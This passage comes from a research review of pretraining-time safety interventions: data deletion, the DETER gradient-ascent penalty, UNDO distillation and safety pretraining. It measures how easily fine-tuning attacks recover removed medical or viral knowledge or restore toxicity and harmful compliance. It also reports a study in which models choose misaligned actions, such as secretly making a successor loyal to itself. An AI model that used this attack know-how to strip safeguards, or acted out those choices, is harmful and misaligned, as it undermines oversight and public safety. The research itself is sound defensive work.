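Another of their experiments shows why recovery tests need a control. They gave the filtered model laboratory measurements on non-viral proteins only, which closed 63% of its original gap in ranking viral mutations. The model had never trained on a viral protein, so it can't have been recalling hidden knowledge. It had presumably become better at ranking mutations in general. The unfiltered model also improved and stayed well ahead.

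### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when the costs are compared in the same units. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning runs would cost about 50 dollars. Post-hoc methods cost so little to undo that deletion can be ten times as durable and still cost less than 100 dollars to undo. The protein study did not test any post-hoc methods, so its results don't contradict the finding that they are less durable than deletion.

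The two studies also fine-tuned for different lengths. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of their models' pretraining tokens. The largest protein model needed up to 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.4% of its pretraining tokens. As a share of pretraining, the protein filter lasted longer than O'Brien and colleagues' entire test. The comparison is rough because an amino acid and a word fragment carry different amounts of information.

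Deletion should offer less protection when an attacker can easily get the missing data. Public databases hold most of the relevant viral proteins in a form ready for training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the cost of computing power won't stop an attacker, since anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more for little extra money. They see the cost of good training text as a bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and exams, a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But the researchers say nobody understands well how the effort spent on a dataset affects the success of an attack.

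The evidence on model size is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining budget to recover the removed knowledge, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. Part of this difference may arise because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, which makes any fixed amount of fine-tuning a smaller share, whereas Maiwald and colleagues' protein models all had the same amount of pretraining data. The larger protein models improved more with each fine-tuning step but had a wider gap to close. Maiwald and colleagues think the amount of fine-tuning needed could become a real obstacle to recovery in much larger models, though they tested no model above 3 billion parameters and trained each only once.

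All these figures are upper limits on the effort needed to recover the knowledge, because a better attack could require less. Maiwald and colleagues tried only one kind of fine-tuning, and O'Brien and colleagues expect other forms of tampering to work better than theirs.

### Distillation after unlearning

A developer who already has a finished model may be able to get much of deletion's durability without filtering the whole corpus. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) uses distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs.

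Researchers first tested an idealized form of unlearning. They took a model that had learned the target domain and trained it to imitate a model that had never seen it. Even with this perfect teacher, a few steps of fine-tuning brought the unwanted ability back. They then trained a student with random starting weights to imitate an ordinary unlearned model. The student picked up the wanted behavior but not the unwanted ability. Durable unlearning therefore depends on the student's starting weights as well as on how closely it imitates a model without the knowledge. This fits the view that unlearning leaves knowledge hidden in the weights, since a random network has no old structure for fine-tuning to reconnect.

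Training a new student takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues propose a compromise called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The developer unlearns the target domain, copies the model, partly scrambles the copy's weights with random noise, and trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise makes the unlearning more durable because it destroys more of the hidden structure, but distillation then takes more computation.

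At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues obtained this result on small language and arithmetic tasks, though UNDO also made unlearning more durable on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues, whose own test ran for 10,000 steps, note that the UNDO experiments covered models of at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps.

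The student can also learn any knowledge that remains in the teacher's outputs. After unlearning, 14 of Anthropic's 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they could answer before, and a student trained on those probabilities could learn the answers too. Unlearning therefore has to suppress the knowledge thoroughly in the outputs, even though it need not remove it from the weights. Many developers already distill large models into smaller ones before release, so for them the main extra step would be unlearning.

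## Penalizing deleted documents during pretraining

Filtering leaves a developer with a large collection of deleted documents. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, periodically takes gradient-ascent steps on the most medical of these documents during pretraining. The aim is to make it harder to teach the model medicine afterward than it would be if the documents had only been deleted.

### The algorithm

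Glarou and Jaggi had a language model label 50,000 educational web pages as medical or not, then trained a simple classifier on the labels to score every document in the corpus. They used two score thresholds. The first removes the highest-scoring documents, up to 20% of the corpus's tokens. On labeled test pages, it catches 99% of medical documents, but only 45% of the documents it removes are medical. The second threshold, used for the penalty, is stricter because wrongly penalizing a document does more harm than wrongly deleting it. It selects only the highest-scoring 5% of the corpus. About 94% of these documents are medical, but they include only about half of all medical documents.

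In the main set-up, training repeats two operations from start to finish:

1. Take 50 ordinary steps on the filtered corpus.
2. Draw a batch from the penalty set and take one gradient-ascent step, with a learning rate $c$ times the current ordinary one.

The multiplier $c$ was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest, which has 1.03 billion parameters. That model trained on about 20 billion tokens in batches of 327,680, which comes to roughly 63,000 ordinary steps and 1,250 ascent steps. The penalty adds about 2% to the computation.

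DETER has no retained-data or KL term, because the ordinary training steps between penalties already preserve the model's other abilities. In a test with a different penalty, adding a KL term more than tripled the compute needed for each intervention and hardly changed the results.

Each kind of step also has its own optimizer state. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and its state is a record of past gradients that it uses to smooth or rescale new ones. Glarou and Jaggi used Muon for most experiments and the more common AdamW for some of the smaller models. Storing the second state increases memory use by about 50% with AdamW and about a third with Muon.

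### Recovery cost

The table shows how many PubMed tokens Glarou and Jaggi needed to bring each model to the PubMed loss of an unfiltered model of the same size. The last column gives the change in loss on ordinary retained text relative to the unfiltered model, before any fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Tokens to recover, deletion only | Tokens to recover, DETER | Ratio | General loss, DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
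| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.05 | +0.02 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.07 | +0.03 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.53 | +0.04 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.36 | +0.01 |

Deletion alone slightly lowered general loss, by 0.02 in the largest model. Adding the penalty raised that model's loss by 0.03 compared with deletion alone, equivalent to a 3% rise in perplexity. That is a small drop in performance for a 20-fold increase in the effort needed for recovery.

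The ratio is less precise than it looks. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the largest filtered model recovered in about two and a half steps and the DETER model in about 51. The ratio would have been about 25 if the filtered model had needed two steps, and 17 if it had needed three. The researchers tuned the attacker's learning rate and warmup but kept the batch size fixed, and smaller batches might have changed both token counts.

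The filtered model recovered quickly partly because its PubMed loss started only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, whereas the DETER model's loss started 8.04 above. Neither the filtered nor the unfiltered model had trained mainly on journal articles, so a few steps of learning how such articles are written could have closed much of the 0.21 gap.

At 521 million parameters, the DETER model's PubMed loss was 11.10 above the unfiltered model's. Guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens gives a total loss of 11.5, so the DETER model was probably worse than random guessing on medical text. A model that had never learned medicine, by contrast, would still predict grammar and ordinary words.

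### Biology and medical questions

The effect on biology is larger than the effect on general loss. Glarou and Jaggi gave the models exam questions without answer options and measured the average loss per token on the correct answer. The table shows the results for the 521-million-parameter models, relative to the unfiltered one. The last column gives the medical test results after they fine-tuned each model just enough to recover on PubMed.

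| Treatment | General | Biology | Medicine | Medicine after PubMed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document deletion | +0.06 | +0.42 | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filtering | +0.15 | +0.73 | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Document deletion, then RMU | +0.24 | +1.12 | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| DETER | +0.28 | +0.80 | +5.33 | +2.32 |

DETER raised the biology loss by 0.80, almost twice the 0.42 increase from deletion alone. After deletion, each token of the correct answer has on average about 66% of the probability the unfiltered model gives it, compared with 45% after DETER. At 113 million parameters, the biology loss rose by 0.99 with DETER and 0.43 with deletion. Token filtering also harmed biology performance more than document deletion did, and at 521 million parameters DETER was only slightly worse than token filtering.

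The last column shows that matching the unfiltered model's PubMed loss did not restore the ability to answer medical questions. The filtered model got slightly worse at them during fine-tuning, perhaps because training on journal articles made short exam answers less likely. The DETER model improved a lot but was still well behind the unfiltered model. The attacker's fine-tuning also raised the DETER model's general test loss from +0.28 to +0.71, making it worse overall.

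DETER's large advantage over token filtering in PubMed recovery may overstate its advantage in protecting medical knowledge. Once both models had recovered on PubMed, their medical test losses were nearly identical, although DETER had needed almost nine times as many tokens to recover. On medical questions, the token-filtered model caught up with DETER as fine-tuning continued, and it did so sooner at 1.03 billion parameters than at 521 million.

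### The same penalty on a finished model

DETER differs from ordinary post-hoc unlearning in several ways, so its success could have more than one cause. An experiment in the paper's appendix comes close to isolating the effect of timing. Glarou and Jaggi took a 521-million-parameter model and applied gradient ascent to the same medical documents after pretraining, replacing the ordinary training steps with a KL term on retained text.

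| Treatment | General loss | PubMed loss | Recovery cost relative to deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | -0.02 | +0.23 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent afterwards | +0.05 to +0.07 | +0.47 to +0.52 | 1.04 to 1.06 |
| RMU afterwards | +0.04 | +3.18 to +3.28 | 1.34 to 1.40 |
| DETER | +0.04 | +11.10 | 13.53 |

The ranges cover runs with Muon and AdamW. Gradient ascent on the finished model increased recovery cost by only about 5%, compared with more than 1,200% for the penalty during pretraining, at a similar general loss. This is strong evidence that the timing matters. The test is imperfect because the KL term also differs from ordinary training and the late penalty raised PubMed loss much less. But running the late penalty for longer would probably have damaged the model's general abilities more.

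In this table, RMU is harder to undo than document deletion, whereas Rathi and Radford found it easier to undo. The results differ because Rathi and Radford applied RMU to an unfiltered model, while Glarou and Jaggi applied it to one that had already undergone deletion. Glarou and Jaggi's result therefore shows that RMU adds a little durability to deletion, not that RMU alone is more durable than deletion. At 1.03 billion parameters, the gain was a factor of 1.47, or about one extra fine-tuning step.

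Glarou and Jaggi gave RMU the same amount of medical text as DETER and chose the most durable settings that kept other abilities roughly comparable. They also tried SimNPO and circuit breaking on finished models, and both were easier to undo than RMU.

### Why the optimizer states must be separate

The model became much worse at biology when ordinary training and the penalty shared one optimizer state. The table compares shared and separate states by their loss on non-medical papers from bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, and on PubMed. Losses are again relative to the unfiltered model.

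| Model and optimizer state | General loss | Biology loss | PubMed loss | Recovery cost relative to deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, 113 million, separate | -0.02 | +0.57 | +0.47 | 1.66 |
| Muon, 113 million, shared | -0.01 | +25.60 | +10.99 | 1.62 |
| AdamW, 113 million, separate | +0.07 | +0.75 | +0.75 | 1.93 |
| AdamW, 113 million, shared | +0.05 | +14.13 | +13.83 | 1.79 |
| AdamW, 224 million, separate | +0.09 | +2.02 | +8.11 | 3.35 |
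| AdamW, 224 million, shared | +0.09 | +54.10 | +25.23 | 2.47 |

In the first pair, sharing raised the biology loss by 25.60 instead of 0.57, but the general loss barely changed, so a developer who checked only general loss would not have noticed the problem. Sharing also made the model appear to know much less about medicine, but nearly all of the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps.

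Sharing momentum between ascent steps, which apply the penalty, and ordinary training steps can cause problems. Suppose a simple optimizer multiplies its record of past gradients by 0.95 at each step, adds the new gradient, and moves the weights along the result. If both kinds of step share this record, an ascent gradient remains in it after the penalty. The next 50 ordinary steps apply that gradient again, scaled by 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and so on, which adds up to about 17.5 further copies. Ordinary gradients also dominate the record when the next ascent step arrives, so much of that step is unrelated to medicine. Muon and AdamW process their records further, so the exact numbers don't apply to them.

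Momentum is only part of the explanation for AdamW, which also scales each weight's update using the size of past gradients. When Glarou and Jaggi separated the momentum but shared the record of gradient sizes, the 113-million-parameter model's general performance became much worse. They don't explain why performance on biology falls so much more than on other retained subjects. Perhaps the filter removes many biology documents along with the medical ones, leaving fewer ordinary examples to repair the damage.

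Separate optimizers have been less useful in post-hoc unlearning. *DualOptim* (2025) proposed one optimizer for forgetting and another for retaining. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *DualOptim+* that this helped image models considerably but language models only marginally. They found that the two objectives don't always conflict in language models, so they designed an optimizer with a shared record and separate corrections for each objective. Nobody has tested this compromise in DETER, where ordinary training and the penalty use very different amounts of data.

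### When to start and how strong to make the penalty

Glarou and Jaggi also delayed the penalty until 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. Deletion still covered the whole run. They kept the number of ascent steps the same, so the steps were closer together when the penalty started later. They also adjusted $c$ to keep general loss similar. The biology figures below average the exam loss over several late checkpoints, so they differ slightly from those given earlier.

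| Parameters | Penalty starts | General loss | Biology test loss | Recovery cost relative to deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0% | +0.02 | +1.01 | 3.05 |
| 113 million | 20% | +0.02 | +0.90 | 3.01 |
| 113 million | 60% | +0.03 | +1.18 | 3.67 |
| 224 million | 0% | +0.03 | +0.73 | 4.07 |
| 224 million | 20% | +0.03 | +0.72 | 6.11 |
| 224 million | 60% | +0.04 | +0.96 | 6.78 |
| 521 million | 0% | +0.04 | +0.70 | 13.53 |
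| 521 million | 60% | +0.04 | +1.02 | 16.01 |

Starting at 60% gave the highest recovery cost at every model size, but it also hurt biology performance the most, so the choice of when to start depends on how much of that performance the developer is willing to lose. Glarou and Jaggi conclude that early starts become more effective as models grow. The evidence is thin because the late start's advantage in recovery cost did not shrink steadily with size. It was 20% in the smallest model, 67% in the middle one and 18% in the largest.

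With the late start, the smallest model's recovery cost was 3.67 times that of deletion. When the researchers instead took an ascent step every 20 ordinary steps from the beginning of training, it was 2.77 times at the same general loss, even though this version took more ascent steps in total. The late start's advantage therefore didn't come only from spacing its ascent steps more closely.

These results don't conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that late filtering is much less effective. A model that trains on medical text before filtering begins has already learned some medicine, whereas DETER removes that text from the start regardless of when the penalty begins.

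Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found some benefit from waiting, though for behavior rather than knowledge. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text, then added rewritten harmful documents and examples of refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. With ordinary text generation, the models that received these additions from 20% or 60% were often the safest. Steering generation with a harm marker, as in *Safety Pretraining*, worked best when the interventions began immediately. An earlier start also gave the model more safety data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing as well as DETER's does.

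Strengthening the penalty eventually stops helping. Glarou and Jaggi varied $c$ in models whose penalty started at 60%. At first, raising $c$ increased recovery cost a lot and general loss only a little. Beyond a certain point, general loss kept rising while recovery cost hardly increased. Larger models gained more recovery cost for the same general loss, and their maximum recovery cost was also higher.

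### Seven penalties compared

Gradient ascent has no lower limit, which can make a finished model collapse, so a gentler loss might seem better for pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi compared seven penalties on 113-million-parameter models trained with AdamW, applying each to the medical tokens in the penalized documents.

| Penalty | What it does on medical text |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Lowers the true token's probability without limit |
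| Truncated gradient ascent | Stops once that probability is below a uniform guess |
| Local entropy | Pulls the 5,000 highest logits toward the average logit |
| Maximum entropy | Pushes the whole prediction toward a uniform guess |
| Uniform-target self-distillation | Moves only the true token toward a uniform guess and keeps the other tokens' relative probabilities |
| Past-self distillation | Imitates an early checkpoint of the same model |
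| Small-model distillation | Imitates a 61-million-parameter model |

Gradient ascent gave the best trade-off between recovery cost and general loss. In the smaller model, past-self distillation raised recovery cost to 1.42 times that of deletion when the model imitated a checkpoint from 5% of the way through training. Gradient ascent on medical tokens reached 1.81 to 1.96 times at about the same general loss. It also appeared to remain the best at 224 million parameters, where the researchers tested only the best-performing penalties.

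Truncated ascent differs only in that it stops when the model's guess is uniform. Going past that point doesn't help if the goal is for the model to know nothing, but it seems to slow relearning. The ordinary steps on retained text presumably prevent the extra ascent from causing general collapse.

The study's seven penalties don't include the unlikelihood loss. It would probably be weak in this setting, because it barely lowers the probability of tokens that are already improbable, as many medical terms are after deletion.

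### Whole documents or medical tokens

Glarou and Jaggi also tried penalizing only the medical tokens, to spare the harmless words in the penalized documents. One version covered about 73% of the tokens in those documents, and a stricter one covered the 20% with the highest medical scores. In the main Muon set-up at 113 million parameters, the two versions raised recovery cost to 2.43 and 2.94 times that of deletion, compared with 3.05 times for penalizing whole documents.

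Only one of the two token-level penalties clearly reduced spillover. With the whole-document penalty, loss rose 1.11 times as much on bioRxiv as on PubMed, so the damage was slightly greater for biology text than for medical text. This ratio was 1.04 for the token-level version with the lower recovery cost and 1.12 for the other. With AdamW, both token-level versions had slightly lower ratios than the whole-document penalty. Deletion alone had the highest ratio with both optimizers, at 1.29 and 1.41, but the ratio doesn't measure the total damage.

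Glarou and Jaggi suggest that errors in the token labels may have weakened the token-level penalty. They also expect this penalty to be more useful in larger training runs, where it would need more documents, including ones with less medical content. They have not tested either idea.

### The penalty without deletion

The penalty also works without deletion, at least in a small model. Glarou and Jaggi trained 113-million-parameter models on the full corpus and applied gradient ascent to the same medical documents. This made the medical knowledge harder to recover, but combining the penalty with deletion gave much more protection at the same general loss.

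Without deletion, ordinary steps teach medicine while ascent steps train against it, so the two partly cancel. The researchers suspect this would be a bigger problem in a larger model, which might have enough capacity to learn both medicine and how to suppress it. They haven't tested the penalty without deletion on larger models, nor have they tried their proposal to combine it with token filtering.

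### Why relearning is slower

It isn't known why the penalty makes medicine harder to relearn, but Glarou and Jaggi suggest a possible reason why gradient ascent worked better than the other losses. Gradient ascent opposes the model's medical predictions without specifying what should replace them, while ordinary training supports useful predictions on everything else. Most of the other penalties specify a replacement, which may interfere with ordinary training. This fits the results for those losses, but truncated ascent doesn't specify a replacement either and still did worse than gradient ascent.

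A high initial loss can't fully explain why models need more fine-tuning to recover after DETER. The models with shared optimizer states began fine-tuning with a much higher PubMed loss than those with separate states, yet they recovered at least as quickly. RMU also raised the loss sharply but added only about one fine-tuning step. DETER must have changed something harder to reverse than the output alone.

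*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) attributes the weakness of post-hoc methods to their objective, which makes the model worse on the target at its current weights but doesn't account for the gradient an attacker will follow from there. This criticism is reasonable, but it can't explain why the same loss works so much better during pretraining, because DETER's ascent steps don't account for the attacker's gradient either.

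Another possibility is that the repeated cycle selects for durable changes. Fifty ordinary steps follow each ascent step and may undo any suppression that is easy to reverse. A penalty applied to a finished model has to survive much less further training. Testing this would require examining the network's internal representations. Glarou and Jaggi list such work as a next step, to find out whether DETER leaves less medical knowledge in the model or organizes it differently.

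### How far the results reach

In absolute terms, the protection is tiny. At 1.03 billion parameters, full recovery on PubMed took 2.09 million tokens, equivalent to 0.010% of the model's pretraining data. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes about $1.3\times10^{16}$ operations, which one modern data-center chip can do in less than a minute. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, but those models were larger and the test was exam accuracy rather than PubMed loss, so the difference doesn't mean that deletion alone is stronger than DETER.

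The large ratios also come only from models trained with Muon. With AdamW, Glarou and Jaggi tested DETER only up to 224 million parameters, where it multiplied the fine-tuning needed for recovery by 3.35 and raised general loss by 0.09. They pretrained each model only once, so the three seeds behind the main recovery figures measure variation in fine-tuning but not between pretraining runs. The trend with size is therefore based on four pretraining runs, all of models far smaller than current ones.

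Medicine may also be a poor guide to weapons biology. Medical text is plentiful and gives the classifier and the penalty many clear examples. Dangerous documents are rarer and harder to tell apart from legitimate research. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's quality or the choice of penalized documents. A medical specialty missing from the penalty set might be easier to restore than the average suggests. The same classifier also sorted the text used to measure general loss, so some of its mistakes could have gone undetected.

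## Whether penalized behavior returns after fine-tuning

A model with no information about a pathogen has to learn many separate facts before it can help anyone use the pathogen as a weapon. But almost any model trained on web text can produce abuse, because insults mostly use common words. The developer can only change how often the model produces abuse, and later fine-tuning only has to make abuse more frequent again.

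Suppose a model answers provocations with abuse 0.1% of the time, which is a log-odds of about -6.9. If fine-tuning raises the log-odds by 6.9 in every context, half of these answers become abusive, and a single change shared across contexts might be enough to cause this. But to restore 1,000 unrelated birth years, fine-tuning would have to supply each one, unless the network still held them. The reasoning about abuse also applies to deception and to complying with harmful requests.

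This suggests that neither deletion nor a penalty will do much to stop someone who wants an abusive model and can fine-tune on abusive data. It may be more useful to ask whether a customer can bring bad behavior back by accident when fine-tuning the model on harmless data.

### What preference training leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model, before and after they used DPO to make it less toxic. Part of each layer consists of neurons that compare the current activations $x$ with a key vector $k_i$. The better the match, the more of its value vector $v_i$ a neuron adds to the activations:

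$$\sum_i \sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i ,$$

where $\sigma$ is close to zero for negative inputs. Some of the value vectors make swear words more likely.

DPO cut the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the weights hardly changed, and the toxic value vectors were still there. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted $x$ away from the keys that activate those vectors. Lee and colleagues then multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which strengthened their remaining activation. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, with no loss of fluency.

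Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later found this account too simple. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, they studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their values after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium but only 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The rest came from small shifts spread across all the neurons, nearly half of which pushed toward toxicity. Adjusting seven neurons would therefore probably not undo DPO in a larger model. But the weights again barely changed, which supports the more basic claim that DPO leaves the ability to write abuse in place.

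Neither study fine-tuned its detoxified models. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) did so in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, using either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones. They report that fine-tuning easily undoes the effects of DPO and NPO. Their own method, REPO, withstood fine-tuning better than the other methods. It trains a small classifier to distinguish toxic from harmless continuations using the activations at each token, and trains the language model to make those activations indistinguishable. A KL term preserves the model's predictions on harmless text.

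This is evidence that the effect of penalizing a finished model wears off easily, at least in the small models tested, which had at most 2 billion parameters. It doesn't show how well the effect of a penalty during pretraining would last, or how either approach compares with deletion.

### Inside a model penalized during pretraining

Coalson and colleagues, who penalized selected toxic tokens throughout pretraining, looked for toxic predictions inside Pythia-1B. They collected 426 prompts for which the untreated model's most likely next word was toxic. They then applied the network's output layer to the activations at each earlier layer to see which words those activations made most likely.

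In the penalized model, the average probability of the toxic words never rose above 0.004 at any layer. In the untreated model and one treated with DPO, it began to climb at around layer 10. These two models differed only in the last three layers, where DPO reduced the final probability from 0.16 to 0.13. The pretraining penalty therefore seems to have changed an earlier part of the computation than DPO did.

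This analysis didn't test fine-tuning. A network could represent abuse in a form that the output layer doesn't translate into swear words, and a few training steps might reconnect that representation to the output. One reason to suspect something like this is the earlier result that the penalized model's output became toxic for every prompt when a "toxicity direction" was subtracted. Coalson and colleagues also didn't include the models trained on filtered text in this analysis, and those might look just as clean.

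The penalized models did resist hostile prompts better. The researchers searched for strings they could add to a prompt to make Pythia-410M produce a chosen toxic reply. These attacks succeeded 22% of the time against the penalized model and about 40% against the untreated and DPO models. But an attacker who can only write prompts has much less power than one who can change the weights.

### Filtering, rewriting and refusals

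*Safety Pretraining* measured how well the effects of several changes to the pretraining text last through later training. The researchers scored each document's harmfulness from 0 to 5. They had a language model rewrite harmful passages to explain the dangers, and turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They also turned these refusals into educational articles about ethics. One version of the model also used the warning marker and steering described earlier.

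All the models had 1.7 billion parameters and received the same kind of instruction tuning, which included training to refuse harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests. The figures from before instruction tuning aren't directly comparable with the others because they come from a different test, in which the model completes a harmful text.

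| Pretraining | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | After math fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Rewriting, refusals and ethics | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| The same, with marker and steering | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

After instruction tuning, all three models looked almost perfectly safe. A developer who stopped testing there would have seen little reason to change the pretraining text. Fine-tuning on math problems then undid most of the ordinary model's refusal training. The paper calls the increase for the safety-pretrained models marginal, but a rise from 0.7% to 23.0% is large, even if smaller than the ordinary model's. The steered model did best, but that result depends on keeping the steering on.

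Deletion alone did worse than no filtering in this test. After the math fine-tuning, a model trained only on documents with a harmfulness score of 0 complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on unfiltered text. The rate fell to 33.6% when the rewritten passages were added, 25.1% when refusals were added, and 23.0% when the ethics articles were added. The researchers think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible and fits the evidence that some toxic text makes toxicity easier to suppress, but the five-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered models could partly reflect chance differences between pretraining runs. The test also measures compliance with requests, so it doesn't show that deletion makes a model more likely to write abuse unprompted.

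In the same paper, the model that learned the marker during pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests after the math fine-tuning, compared with about 30% for the model that learned it only during instruction tuning. This suggests that an intervention lasts longer if it starts in pretraining, as with gradient ascent on medical text. However, the first model also seems to have had the rewritten text and refusals, which may explain part of the difference.

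Sam and colleagues used the same model design and rewritten data, and the two teams overlap, so their results are not independent evidence. They tested models that received the rewritten text and refusals starting at different points in pretraining, and one trained only on safe text, which amounts to deletion. With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe before instruction tuning. The starting point mattered most after fine-tuning on math problems, when the safest models were those whose interventions began immediately or after 20% of pretraining. Safety did not rise steadily with the amount of added safety data, so the amount alone can't explain the results.

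### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens safety

Fine-tuning on math problems may weaken a model's safety more than fine-tuning on most other harmless data. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples. When they chose examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers, attacks on the model succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% when they chose examples at random. A disproportionate number of the examples chosen by gradient were lists or math questions.

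As with spillover, the explanation is that texts can have similar gradients without looking alike. Reddy and colleagues used gradient similarity to clean Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients aligned best with those of unsafe answers, which cut the success rate of adversarial prompts by up to 22% compared with training on the full dataset. Filtering by a language model's judgment of the content worked less well.

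A developer can't conclude much from fine-tuning on a single harmless dataset, because a model that stays safe after fine-tuning on recipes might become unsafe after fine-tuning on arithmetic.

### Deleting or adding text about misaligned AI

Web text contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn such behavior from this kind of text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they used a word list to delete most text about AI, which removed about 9% of documents, and replaced it with other text. For others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

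In the test, each model played an AI system choosing between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after the same instruction tuning and DPO.

| Pretraining text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| AI text deleted | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
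| Bad examples added only at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| AI text deleted and good examples added | 4.2% | 15.6% |

Deletion gave a 14-point advantage over unfiltered text, but later training reduced it to 4 points. Adding good examples worked much better, and most of the effect survived later training. The model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining ended up slightly better than the one trained on filtered text, which Tice and colleagues think may be another case of bad data making a tendency easier to correct. This is not much of a reason to add such text, though, because the same kind of text did lasting harm when it was used at the end of pretraining.

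The researchers wrote the synthetic documents to match many of the test questions, which should favor the models trained on good examples. But on questions with no matching documents, adding good examples still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, measured before later training.

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates generally changed little, unlike the compliance rates in *Safety Pretraining*. There may have been less to undo, since the earlier instruction tuning and DPO had changed most of these models only moderately, whereas refusal training had cut compliance almost to zero. Choosing between two written options is also a different task from refusing a request.

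The models' starting tendency survived ordinary further training but not a small amount of harmful fine-tuning. The researchers trained four of the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained after harmful data was deleted and the one trained on good examples. No pretraining text gave consistent protection.

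### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have deleted and penalized the same behavioral data and then fine-tuned both models to see whether the behavior returns. Glarou and Jaggi made this comparison for medical knowledge. For toxicity, Coalson and colleagues come closest, because they trained filtered and penalized models on the same corpus. But they chose the deleted examples and the penalized tokens by different methods, and they did not test whether toxicity returned after fine-tuning.

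In the experiment, researchers would label the toxic sentences in a corpus once and use those labels for every treatment. They would train one model on all the text, one with the toxic sentences replaced by clean text, one with the loss on those sentences masked, and one with a penalty on them. A fifth model would receive the penalty only after ordinary pretraining, to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of its timing. Each treatment would need several pretraining runs, because differences of a few points between single runs are hard to interpret.

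The penalized model would probably start out less toxic than the filtered one, as it did in the tests by Coalson and colleagues. It could then take longer to reach a given level of toxicity just because it started lower. The researchers should therefore also test a model with a weaker penalty, chosen so that it starts out as toxic as the filtered one, and report toxicity throughout fine-tuning, not just at the end.

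They would then fine-tune copies of every model on three kinds of data:

- **Harmless text**, including several datasets, since some weaken safety far more than others. If toxicity rises in the penalized model but not in the filtered one, the penalty was probably hiding a tendency that the model had kept.
- **One kind of abuse**, such as insults about people's looks, followed by a test on other kinds, such as threats or slurs. If the other kinds return sooner in the penalized model, it probably still had a general tendency toward abuse that the training reactivated.
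- **Narrowly bad advice**, to see whether either treatment limits the spread of misbehavior to unrelated subjects.

Evaluators should tune the attacker's learning rate separately for each model. The test should also measure fluency and score toxicity with a classifier that was not used to label the corpus.

It is hard to predict whether the effect of penalizing or deleting harmful data would last longer. The results with NPO suggest that fine-tuning would quickly undo a penalty applied to a finished model. The medical experiments suggest that a penalty during pretraining could outlast deletion. However, the attacker in those experiments had to teach the model a large body of facts, while a few examples may be enough to restore a tendency toward abuse.
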